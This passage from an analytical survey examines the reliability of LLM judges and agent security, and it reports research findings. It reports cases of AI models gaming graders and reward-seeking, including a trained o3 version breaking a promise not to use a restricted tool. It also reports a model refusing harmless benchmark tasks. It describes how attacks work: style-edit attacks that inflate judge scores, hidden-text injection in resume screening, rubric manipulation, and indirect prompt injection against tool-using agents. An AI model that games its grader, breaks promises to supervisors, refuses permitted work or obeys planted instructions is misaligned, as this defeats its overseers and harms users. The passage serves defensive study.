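The context holds the instructions, the criteria and any examples. The judge returns a score or label for a single item, picks the better of two, or ranks several. Developers often write the criteria as a *rubric*, which lists what the judge should look for and how much each thing counts. The refund shop could have a judge rate each of its claim-writing chatbot's drafts on a scale of 1 to 9, or choose between drafts from the chatbot's old and new versions.

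A leaderboard ranks chatbots by how often a judge model prefers their answers. A company training a chatbot uses the judge's scores as rewards, a content filter blocks whatever the judge labels harmful, and an employer's software rejects or advances applicants based on its verdicts. Random mistakes largely cancel out over the thousands of verdicts behind a leaderboard, but mistakes that always favour the same kind of answer don't, however many verdicts are combined. In hiring, even a random mistake matters, because a single verdict can decide someone's application.

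### The case for model judges

Model judges are cheap. Deußer and colleagues got hundreds of thousands of answers from Jev for less than $10, far less than human graders would have cost.

Model judges are also consistent. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, each judge 100 pairs of chatbot answers from two public benchmarks. Repeating the same request changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and neutrally asking the models to reconsider changed none.

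The evidence on agreement with people is more mixed. Dutta and Moharir had human preferences for 86 of the pairs, and the judges matched them 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. But people often disagree with each other too. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three people with technical hiring experience whether candidates matched jobs, and all three agreed on only 25 of 61 pairs. Model judges seem to agree with people more on narrower questions. Al Masoud and colleagues summarise a healthcare review which found that model judges align well with clinicians on objective criteria such as factual accuracy and grammar.

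These figures come from ordinary work that wasn't written to score well with the judge model. A judge model can also be consistent however biased it is, since one that always picks the longer answer will give the same verdict every time a comparison is repeated.

### Position, length, style and self-preference

A judge has *position bias* if it favours an answer because of where the answer appears. Researchers usually correct for this by asking twice, with the order reversed. Suppose that the judge rates two answers *q*_A and *q*_B and that first place adds a bonus *b*. Answer A's lead is then:

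with A first: *q*_A − *q*_B + *b*

with B first: *q*_A − *q*_B − *b*

The average is *q*_A − *q*_B, so the bonus disappears. If the judge names only a winner, two answers whose quality differs by less than *b* each win once, which counts as a tie. The effect may be small in some models. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, reordering the options rarely changed Jev's answers.

Researchers have to estimate the size of a judge's preference for long answers because swapping the order of the answers doesn't cancel it. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) edited the style of chatbot answers and recorded how the scores from five model judges changed. They then fitted a linear model that predicted each change from 18 features of the text. All five judges gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers with more italics. They disagreed on other features, such as special characters,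 which Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B rewarded and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 penalised. Switching judges could therefore change a company's leaderboard even if the chatbots stayed the same.

Some of the preference for longer answers may be legitimate, because a longer answer can contain more information. Yang and colleagues meant their edits to preserve the meaning, and a language model rated most of the edited answers as more than 90% similar to the originals, but the edits could still have added content.

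Judges may also favour answers from their own model family, a bias for which Yang and colleagues cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024). This bias is hard to measure because those answers may be better, so a fair test needs independent ratings of the same answers.

### Raising a score by changing the style

Yang and colleagues fitted those preferences to data from an attack called BITE. The attacker starts with a good answer and has eight kinds of stylistic edit to choose from, such as changing its length or tone. A helper model makes the edit, the judge scores the result, and the attacker uses the change in score to choose the next edit. The choice follows a standard method for trading off exploration against exploitation:

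value of an edit = predicted gain in score + bonus for uncertainty about that gain

The bonus makes the attacker try edits whose effect on this judge is still unclear. Within 25 attempts per question, BITE raised the average score by 1.3 to 2.0 points on a 9-point scale, depending on the judge. Standard prompt injections raised it by 0.4 to 1.3 points, although most of those had only one attempt. More than 65% of the attacks succeeded, meaning the final answer scored higher than the original. This criterion is lenient because, if a judge's scores vary at all between calls, an attacker who keeps the best of 25 attempts will often succeed by luck.

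A second test, in which judges reviewed research papers, gives a better idea of where the gains come from. Yang and colleagues compared BITE with choosing edits at random and with repeatedly rewriting the text only for clarity.

| Judge | Original score | Rewritten for clarity | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
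| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |

On every judge except o3-mini, random edits achieved at least 84% of BITE's gain, and rewriting for clarity achieved more than half. So anyone allowed to resubmit could cause most of the harm without a clever strategy. Rewriting for clarity is also hard to call manipulation, since a human reviewer might reasonably prefer a clearer paper.

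Attacks tuned to one judge transferred poorly to others. A company could therefore score important work with several judges, or with one that outsiders can't query. A more common defence, *style control*, estimates how much of a score comes from surface features such as length and headings, then subtracts that amount. It barely changed the scores of attacked answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits subtler preferences. But they also found that all five judges reward length, so the correction may have underestimated length's effect on the scores.

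### Planted text, poisoned training and edited rubrics

Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works for their survey and reviewed 45 in detail. Most of the 45 use models as judges and don't attack them. The attacks in the survey differ mainly in what the attacker can change.

| What the attacker changes | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Adds a phrase of a few words to the graded text | Success rates up to about 70% |
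| Adds text optimised by computer against the judge | The judge picks the attacker's answer 89% to 99% of the time |
| Inserts emoji into harmful text | One filter's detection rate falls from 71.9% to 3.5% |
| Poisons 1% of the judge's training data | The attacker's score roughly triples |
| Rewords the rubric | Accuracy on one set of tasks falls by up to 27.9% |

The rates have different denominators, so they don't show which attack is worst. The emoji figure, for example, comes from the most vulnerable filter, and the average drop was about 12%.

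Raina and colleagues (2024) found the short phrases using a small open model, then used them successfully on larger ones, including GPT-3.5. Judges that gave a single score, as the refund shop's model does, were much easier to fool than judges that compared two texts. Maloyan and Namiot (2025) tested four kinds of injection on five judges. On average, the attacks succeeded 50% to 68% of the time on open models and 27% to 44% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Attackers evaded individual defences 32% to 67% of the time, but a committee of seven different models reduced the success rate to between 10% and 19%.

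The rubric attack shows most directly why a judge's agreement with people is a poor guide to its robustness. Ding and colleagues (2026) searched for small changes to a rubric's wording that kept the judge's agreement with a trusted benchmark at about 0.85 while making its verdicts worse on other tasks. Accuracy fell by up to 9.5% on judgments of helpfulness and 27.9% on judgments of harmlessness. Independent evaluators rated the altered rubrics as better written than the originals. A chatbot trained on the resulting verdicts picked up the bias too. The problem didn't show up on the benchmark because the search was constrained to preserve agreement with it. A company should therefore keep some human-labelled cases from its own application hidden from everyone who edits the rubric.

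### Asking a judge to think again

Dutta and Moharir also tested whether stable verdicts change when challenged. After each verdict, they argued for the answer the judge had rejected by expressing doubt, claiming that experts disagreed or offering reasons. The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts overall. When the challenge cited experts, they reversed 74%, and their agreement with human preferences fell from 67% to 48%.

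Among the reversals that could be checked against human labels, 64% changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. Most went in this direction because 68% of the verdicts were correct to begin with, even though wrong verdicts were reversed slightly more often (54%) than correct ones (45%).

Because the challenge always opposed the verdict, this test can't separate persuasion from a general tendency to back down. In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to the verdict. The judges reversed 19.4% of verdicts, but they ended up with the answer argued for no more often than after a neutral request. These figures imply that the judges reversed a verdict about as often when the challenge supported it as when the challenge opposed it, so the reversals seem to have come from being challenged at all, whatever the argument. The figures also imply that opposing challenges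 succeeded only about 18% of the time in this test. The change in how answers were chosen doesn't explain why that is so far below 49%.

The judges' stated confidence was no use as a warning, because it was at least 70 out of 100 for every verdict, including those that later reversed. Disagreement between the two judges was a better warning. In the first test, verdicts reversed 75% of the time on the 17 pairs where the judges had initially disagreed and 43% of the time on the other 83. If the refund shop lets customers appeal, it should send new evidence to a fresh query or a clerk instead of letting customers argue with the model that refused them.

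### Screening job applicants

An applicant benefits from a high rating and writes the document that the screening model reads, much like a customer claiming a refund. The applicant can also hide an attack in text that is invisible on the page, because software can still extract it.

Mu and colleagues drew 150 plausible job-candidate pairs from 1,000 real LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements, and had each model label the candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then added hidden text to the profile in one of four places and counted an attack as successful if the label rose. The text took four forms: an instruction to rate the candidate highly, keywords from the advertisement, invented work experience, and false notices that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements.

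| Share of candidates whose label rose | Instruction | Keywords | Invented experience | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |

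False notices about the job worked best on most models. Mu and colleagues take this as evidence that changing the criteria works better than giving an order. But the order they tested was a single sentence, while the false notices ran to many lines and included orders to give the top label, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the criteria.

The last row is also odd because even a list of keywords, the weakest attack on three of the other four models in the table, raised nearly every candidate's label. Mu and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training is responsible, because it focuses on harmful outputs and a good rating for a weak candidate is not harmful in that sense. But four very different texts had the same effect, so their content may not matter. Adding harmless text of the same length would help settle this.

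The labels were unreliable even without an attack. Three models gave the same label in only 20.7% of 463 cases. DeepSeek's model labeled 80.3% of candidates at least a potential match, while Gemini did so for only 19.9%. It is easier to raise the labels of a strict model than those of one that already gives top labels, so the success rates partly reflect how strict each model is. The 19 candidates whom all three human raters had rejected give a better indication of the harm. The models wrongly passed 5.3% of them without an attack and 42.2% under attack.

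Two defences against cheating significantly harmed honest applicants. One added a line to the prompt telling the model to reject anyone who tries to cheat. The other, FIDS, trained a model on general conversations with unrelated instructions inserted, so that it would learn to flag those instructions.

| Defence | Average fall in attack success | Honest candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.2% |
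| Prompt | 10.1 points | 33.7% |
| FIDS | 15.4 points | 35.9% |
| Both | 26.3 points | 26.8% |

Mu and colleagues report that using both raised false rejections by 19.4 percentage points. About 42% of the applicants who would have passed no longer did. The prompt alone barely reduced the success rate of the false notices, from 80.9% to 80.7%.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) takes a different approach called *channel separation*. The software deletes any copies of its reserved markers from the applicant's text, puts the text between those markers, and tells the model in the trusted part of the prompt that everything between them is data. Before that, three filters remove invisible text, normalise unusual characters and delete phrases that look like instructions.

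Barach's benchmark has 104 synthetic resumes, 72 of them with a planted instruction. It compares each of these 72 with the same resume without the instruction. An attack succeeds if the screener follows the instruction, if the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100, or if the verdict moves to the most favourable class.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
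| Markers only | 0% |
| Filters and markers | 0% |

The zeros come from a simulated screener, not a language model. To make the benchmark reproducible, Barach gave the screener a fixed rule: it obeys instructions outside the markers and ignores those inside. Barach says that a real model would respect the markers only partly, but argues that separation should still outperform filtering. The benchmark can't support that claim, because the fixed rule guarantees the result. On a real model, Jev, markers around outsiders' comments stopped only a little over half of the replayed LEVER attacks, although those attacks used arguments rather than orders.

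The detection results don't depend on the simulated screener. Barach's detectors found 68 of the 72 planted instructions and raised no false alarms on 32 clean resumes. The four instructions they missed were all in plain view and worded to avoid the filter. Software can find hidden text whatever it says, so an applicant trying to avoid detection would have to leave the instruction where a recruiter might read it. With only 32 clean resumes tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, so Barach's advice to send flagged resumes to a person rather than reject them is sensible. No arrangement of markers would help against an applicant who openly lists a job they never had, because the model is supposed to evaluate that text.

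### Optimising against a reward model

A chatbot in training may get millions of attempts to fool a judge, far more than the few an applicant gets. Companies train on a reward model's scores because human ratings are expensive, but that expense also makes it hard to measure when the training starts to do harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by three OpenAI researchers, avoided this problem by using a model in place of human raters.

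The researchers treated the scores of one large reward model, the *gold* model, as the truth. They used it to pick the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller *proxy* models on most of those choices. They then optimised a chatbot for the proxy's score in two ways and tracked the gold score. Best-of-*n* generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that highly scored responses become more likely.

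To compare amounts of optimisation, they measured how far the chatbot's responses had moved from the original ones, using a standard quantity called the KL divergence. For best-of-*n* it depends only on *n*:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

With *d* as the square root of this divergence, two curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

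Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Setting the slope to zero shows that quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*n* and at log *d* = α/β − 1 for reinforcement learning.

If α were 0.8 and β 0.2 for the refund shop's claim-writing chatbot, the best-of-*n* curve would give:

| Drafts to choose from | *d* | True quality of the chosen draft |
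|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.53 |

The proxy score would keep rising all the way down the table, so the shop couldn't use it to find the turning point. The shop would need people to rate some of the chosen drafts.

The researchers chose the best-of-*n* curve using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its original version. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original version worked like stopping early and didn't improve the best trade-off, though the researchers thought this result might depend on their settings.

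Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed, independent errors can't fully explain the downturn, because it never makes the true value fall. The experiment can't show how soon human satisfaction would peak, because the gold model only approximates what people want.

Later work found that a model in training can cheat some graders very easily. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose study Al Masoud and colleagues describe, tested language models that reward answers they judge correct. Content-free responses, such as a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that introduces reasoning, earned a false reward in up to 80% of cases. A chatbot might produce such a response by accident, and training would then make these responses more common.

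### Models that learn what the grader rewards

A falling gold score shows that the responses got worse, but not what the chatbot learned. It may have picked up a few bad habits, or it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies the second possibility, which it calls *reward-seeking*. This differs from *reward hacking*, which is exploiting flaws in the grading to get a high score. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that a model can reward hack out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult software tests, without representing the grader.

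Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that wants a high grade and a model that wants to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards some feature *f* and another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences exchanged, and compared how often each copy's output had the feature:

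grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* − rate of *f* when the other authority prefers *f*

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader and negative if it follows the other authority. The researchers didn't simply state the preferences in the prompt, because models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On harmless questions of programming style, the grader gap, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, tended to grow during training. Gaps between pairs of other authorities changed little, so the models had not just become more obedient in general.

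In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task turned out to be impossible without it.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believes the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. In the late version, the belief that the grader rewards finishing left the rate of broken promises close to its level before the documents, while the belief that the grader rewards honesty lowered it. The late version may have already assumed that finishing is what counts. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also lowered all the rates by making honesty more salient, but that would affect both copies and so can't easily explain the gap.

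Two checks support the method. When the researchers trained models to please the user, the grader or the developer, each model's largest gap on short programming tasks favoured the authority it had been trained to please. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack, and that version had a mean gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. None of these experiments tested the o3 that OpenAI released, which also had safety training.

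The finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's project for a training course, and it used a different model, so it does more to limit how far the o3 result generalises than to contradict it.

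Diversity of training may be one reason why models differ. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is diverse enough. A plausible explanation is that a trick that exploits one grader earns reward only from that grader, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards is useful on every task. Researchers could test this by training copies of one open model on narrower and broader sets of tasks and comparing their grader gaps. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, which might help to explain any difference. If diversity does have this effect, developers can't rely on adding more kinds of task to stop a model from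 gaming its grader, because the variety that removes narrow tricks would also favour the general habit.

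## Experiments on agents and the limits placed on their actions

A model judge returns a verdict and other software decides what to do with it, whereas an agent's model chooses the actions itself, one tool call at a time, using the result of each call to choose the next. Suppose the refund shop stops asking a model one question about each claim and instead uses an agent that can read customers' tickets, look up orders, issue refunds and send email. A wrong output can then cause any action those tools allow, including ones unrelated to the claim.

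### From a request to a changed account

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that AI agents run. The conversation is a list of messages from the developer, the user, the model and the tools. At each step, a program joins the list into a single text and sends it to the model, which returns either a final reply or a request to call a tool. The program makes any requested call and adds the result to the list.

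Suppose a clerk tells the agent to deal with ticket 4417, in which a customer asks for a refund.

| Stage | What happens | What the customer's text can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The clerk's instruction enters the conversation | Nothing |
| First output | The model asks to read the ticket | Nothing |
| Retrieved content | The program adds the customer's message to the conversation | The model's next input, which also contains the clerk's instruction |
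| Second output | The model asks for a refund and fills in the order, amount and account | Which tool the model picks and what it fills in |
| Execution | The program makes the call with the shop's payment key | The shop's money, because the payment system accepts the key |
| Changed state | The money moves and a note goes into the customer's file | Any later step or other agent that reads the note |

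The customer has no authority to issue refunds. If the message gets the model to request one, the program makes the call with the shop's authority. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses powers it holds on behalf of one party to act for another. In the classic example, a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file, but its users don't. A user names the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites it. The operating system checks only whether the compiler may write there, and the payment system checks only whether the shop's key is genuine, so neither detects that the program is acting for someone who lacks that authority.

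### What the benchmarks count

Wu and Lim's experiment on Jev takes its test set from *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which combines 17 user requests with 62 attackers' goals to make 1,054 cases. An attack succeeds if the agent's next action after reading the planted instruction is the harmful one. For data theft, the agent must both retrieve the data and send it out. An agent built on GPT-4 carried out 24% of the attacks, and 47% when the researchers added a standard phrase to strengthen the planted instruction.

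Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the test more realistic in *AgentDojo*, where the agent must complete the whole task in a simulated workplace, messaging service, travel agency or bank. The first version has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each of which pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. Code checks the simulated accounts afterwards to see, for example, whether money was transferred or an email was sent, because a planted instruction might also fool a model used as a judge. Debenedetti and colleagues report the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack with no harmful side effects, and the share of cases in which the attacker's goal was met. No model tested in 2024 completed more than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best agents.

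Recent models resist the same kind of attack much better. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. With no added defence, GPT-5.5 carried out none of them and Claude Fable 5 carried out 1.5%, compared with 36.1% for the older GPT-4.1. A model can also have a low rate because it is too weak, since a model that can't follow the user's instructions often can't follow an attacker's either. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite carried out only 2.1% of the attacks, but it completed only 27.8% of its ordinary tasks.

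Other 2026 tests found worse results. Across the models in *INFUSE* (2026), 19.6% of attacked runs ended in a compromise according to a model judge, and 15.4% according to a rule-based check. GPT-5 often treated instructions planted in files as a legitimate part of its task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who looked only at the finished work would often have missed the attack. *StepGuard* (2026) uses AgentDyn alongside AgentDojo. AgentDyn has longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so an agent that ignores every instruction in a document would fail them.

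*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. When the request named no action, as in "do everything on my to-do list", a fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent. When the request at least named the action, the attack succeeded 43% to 64% of the time. A workplace request such as "deal with ticket 4417" also names no action, so it belongs to the riskier group.

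*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test with human attackers, a public competition. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from late 2025 and succeeded 8,648 times. A successful attack had to cause a harmful action and, in most of the 41 scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

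Dziemian and colleagues call these figures an upper bound because participants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to cause. That is fair for a single attempt by an outsider who knows less, but an attacker who sends a hundred messages, each with an independent 0.5% chance of success, has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). In the competition, successes on each model kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts.

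### Resistance inside the model and limits outside it

One response is to try to make the model harder to fool. Developers train models to give the user's instructions priority, mark untrusted text as data, repeat the user's request after it, or screen it with a filter. Most of these measures are easy to add, and *AttriGuard* (2026) found that agents with simple filters ran about as fast as those without. But in Ma and colleagues' tests, two filters cut the number of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half, because they also removed text that the agent needed. Many defences based on training, prompting or filtering also proved much weaker when researchers let attacks adapt to them than they had appeared in fixed tests. Designs that track where information came from resisted these adaptive attacks better.

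The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and to limit what its output can do. The simplest limits are typed outputs and the validation and encoding that OWASP recommends. They guarantee the form of a call with very little overhead, but they would still accept an amount of 900 when the correct amount is 100.

*Least privilege* gives an agent only the tools and data that its task requires. AgentDojo includes a version called Tool Filter, in which the model picks the tools it needs before reading any outside text and the software disables the rest. In Costa and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, this cut successful attacks from 152 to 20. Progent, a more elaborate system, applies rules to individual tool calls. In Ma and colleagues' tests on three types of task, it lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points, and no more than 11% of attacks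 succeeded on any type. However, it uses a lot of computation. Figures in *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) imply that an agent with Progent processes at least 2.8 times as many tokens as one with no defence.

The refund agent needs the refund tool to do its job, so removing tools can't protect it from every false claim. But the shop can limit what the tool can do. For each ticket, it could issue a temporary key that allows refunds only for that order, up to the price paid, and only to the original card. A successful attack would then cost the shop at most 100.

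### Planning before reading

Willison proposed a stronger separation in 2023, the *dual LLM* pattern. A privileged model plans and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model without tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this into a complete system. As Peters-Gill and colleagues explain, the privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program for the whole task. A special interpreter runs the program. It tags each value with *capabilities*, which record where the value came from and who may read it, and checks them against the developer's policies before every tool call.

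Suppose the clerk asks the agent to refund ticket 4417 if the goods arrived damaged. Before any model has read the ticket, the privileged model writes this plan:

| Step in the plan | Result | Source the interpreter records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the ticket | The message and the order number | Customer for the message, shop for the order number |
| 2. Fetch the order | Price of 100 and the original card | Shop |
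| 3. Fetch the delivery record | Whether the courier noted damage | Courier |
| 4. Ask the quarantined model whether the message reports damage | Yes or no | Customer |
| 5. If steps 3 and 4 both say yes, refund the price to the card; otherwise send the ticket to the clerk | A refund or a referral | Policy check: price and card must come from the shop |

Now suppose the message includes an order to pay 900 to a different account. The quarantined model might follow the order, but it has no payment tool and the plan accepts only a yes or a no from it. The order never reaches the privileged model, so the plan stays the same. Even if the plan had taken the account number from the message, the policy check in step 5 would have blocked the payment. The shop loses nothing unless the courier's record is wrong as well.

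The result depends heavily on step 3. Suppose the shop has no delivery record, so the quarantined model judges in step 4 whether the claim is valid, and the agent pays in step 5 if the answer is yes. The customer can influence only that answer, but it determines whether the agent pays. A dishonest customer who gets the model to answer yes receives 100. The payment is wrong even though the agent follows its plan exactly and takes the price and the card from the right source.

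*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that this example shows. *Control-flow integrity* means that untrusted data can't add or reorder actions. *Data-flow security* means that it can't corrupt the values the actions use or the conditions that choose between them. Separating the models guarantees only control-flow integrity. Policies on the sources of values add some data-flow security, but they can't verify that a permitted value is true. The Provenance Gate would keep the message out of the final decision, including any legitimate evidence it contained.

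### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues gave every agent in the system its own copy of CaMeL. They ran it with no policies, so their results show only the effect of fixing the plan.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
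| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The task columns cover 97 tasks with no attack, and the attack columns cover 949 attacks. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but also prevented the model from completing about half the tasks. With GPT-5.5, it lowered task completion by 13 percentage points and stopped no attacks, because none succeeded even without it. The reason to use CaMeL with a strong model is therefore to stop attacks that this benchmark doesn't contain, and the competition results suggest that such attacks exist. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its score understates its ability. On the other 45, CaMeL reduced its completion rate from 91.1% to 84.4%.

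Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a ticket concerns two orders, an ordinary agent can look up the second one, but a CaMeL agent can only if its plan allowed for it. The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since almost every click depends on what the screen shows. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write out fallbacks in advance. Plans then averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan never ran. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

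CaMeL also takes more computation. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task. *AttriGuard*, which used other models, reports that CaMeL took ten to a hundred times as long as an undefended agent. That delay might be acceptable to a clerk handling a refund, but probably not to a customer waiting in a chat window.

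The guarantee also holds only if the interpreter is correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that features CaMeL takes from Python make it hard to prove how information moves through a program, and recommends a purpose-built language. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current interpreter misses some indirect dependencies between values.

### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is less rigid than CaMeL because the planner chooses one action at a time. Every piece of data has a label for *integrity*, which is trusted or untrusted, and a label for *confidentiality*, which lists who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces gets the most restrictive combination:

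trusted + untrusted = untrusted

readers {A, B, C} + readers {B, C, D} = readers {B, C}

Suppose the refund agent drafts a reply using the order record, which the customer and staff may read, and the shop's fraud notes, which only staff may read. Because the draft uses the fraud notes, only staff may read it, and the software blocks the agent from emailing it to the customer. A second policy blocks consequential actions, such as payments, when untrusted data has influenced the choice to take them.

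Under these rules, reading a single customer message would stop the agent from paying anyone for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in named variables. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or query a quarantined model about it. The planner can also open the variable, but doing so makes the planner's context untrusted.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and never with them on. Hiding data from the planner is therefore not enough if the planner can choose to read it. The result with the checks on also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted whenever the benchmark contained an attack on it, so no attack could come from a field they had trusted by mistake. A company has to work out for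 itself which fields outsiders can write to, and the guarantee doesn't cover any that the company misses.

| Tasks completed with no attack, GPT-4o | Workplace | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The basic agent completed about 82% of tasks without policies, while FIDES completed about 52% with them, weighted by the number of tasks in each environment. Some of the loss is intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. Other failures came from GPT-4o mixing up variables, and a better reasoning model, o1, raised the completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

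Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this comparison is unfair to FIDES because companies rarely let an unprotected agent act freely. Many products ask a person to approve each consequential action. The researchers therefore counted the tasks that an agent could finish without any approval. With the model o3-mini, a basic agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without approval, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, which tells the planner what the policies are so that it can take them into account, finished 59.1%.

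They also tested Prudentia on WASP, a set of 84 attacks on agents that use a web browser. Across four models, between 14.6% and 61.1% of the attacks diverted a basic agent. None diverted Prudentia, which completed at least as many tasks. But the users' tasks in WASP are posting a comment and upvoting a post, and the agent can do both without reading the untrusted text. Settling a refund claim is harder because the untrusted text is part of the evidence.

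FIDES can handle such cases by having the quarantined model reduce the text to a yes or no. The label records that the answer is untrusted but carries only one bit, and a policy may allow one-bit answers to influence consequential actions. Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that checks whether an email asks for a meeting. The exception is sensible for a calendar because one bit is unlikely to hold a harmful instruction. For the refund shop, it would reopen the gap in the plan without a delivery record. Kolluri and colleagues also note that these guarantees don't cover ordinary model errors, such as misreading what the user wanted.

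### Choosing a narrower design

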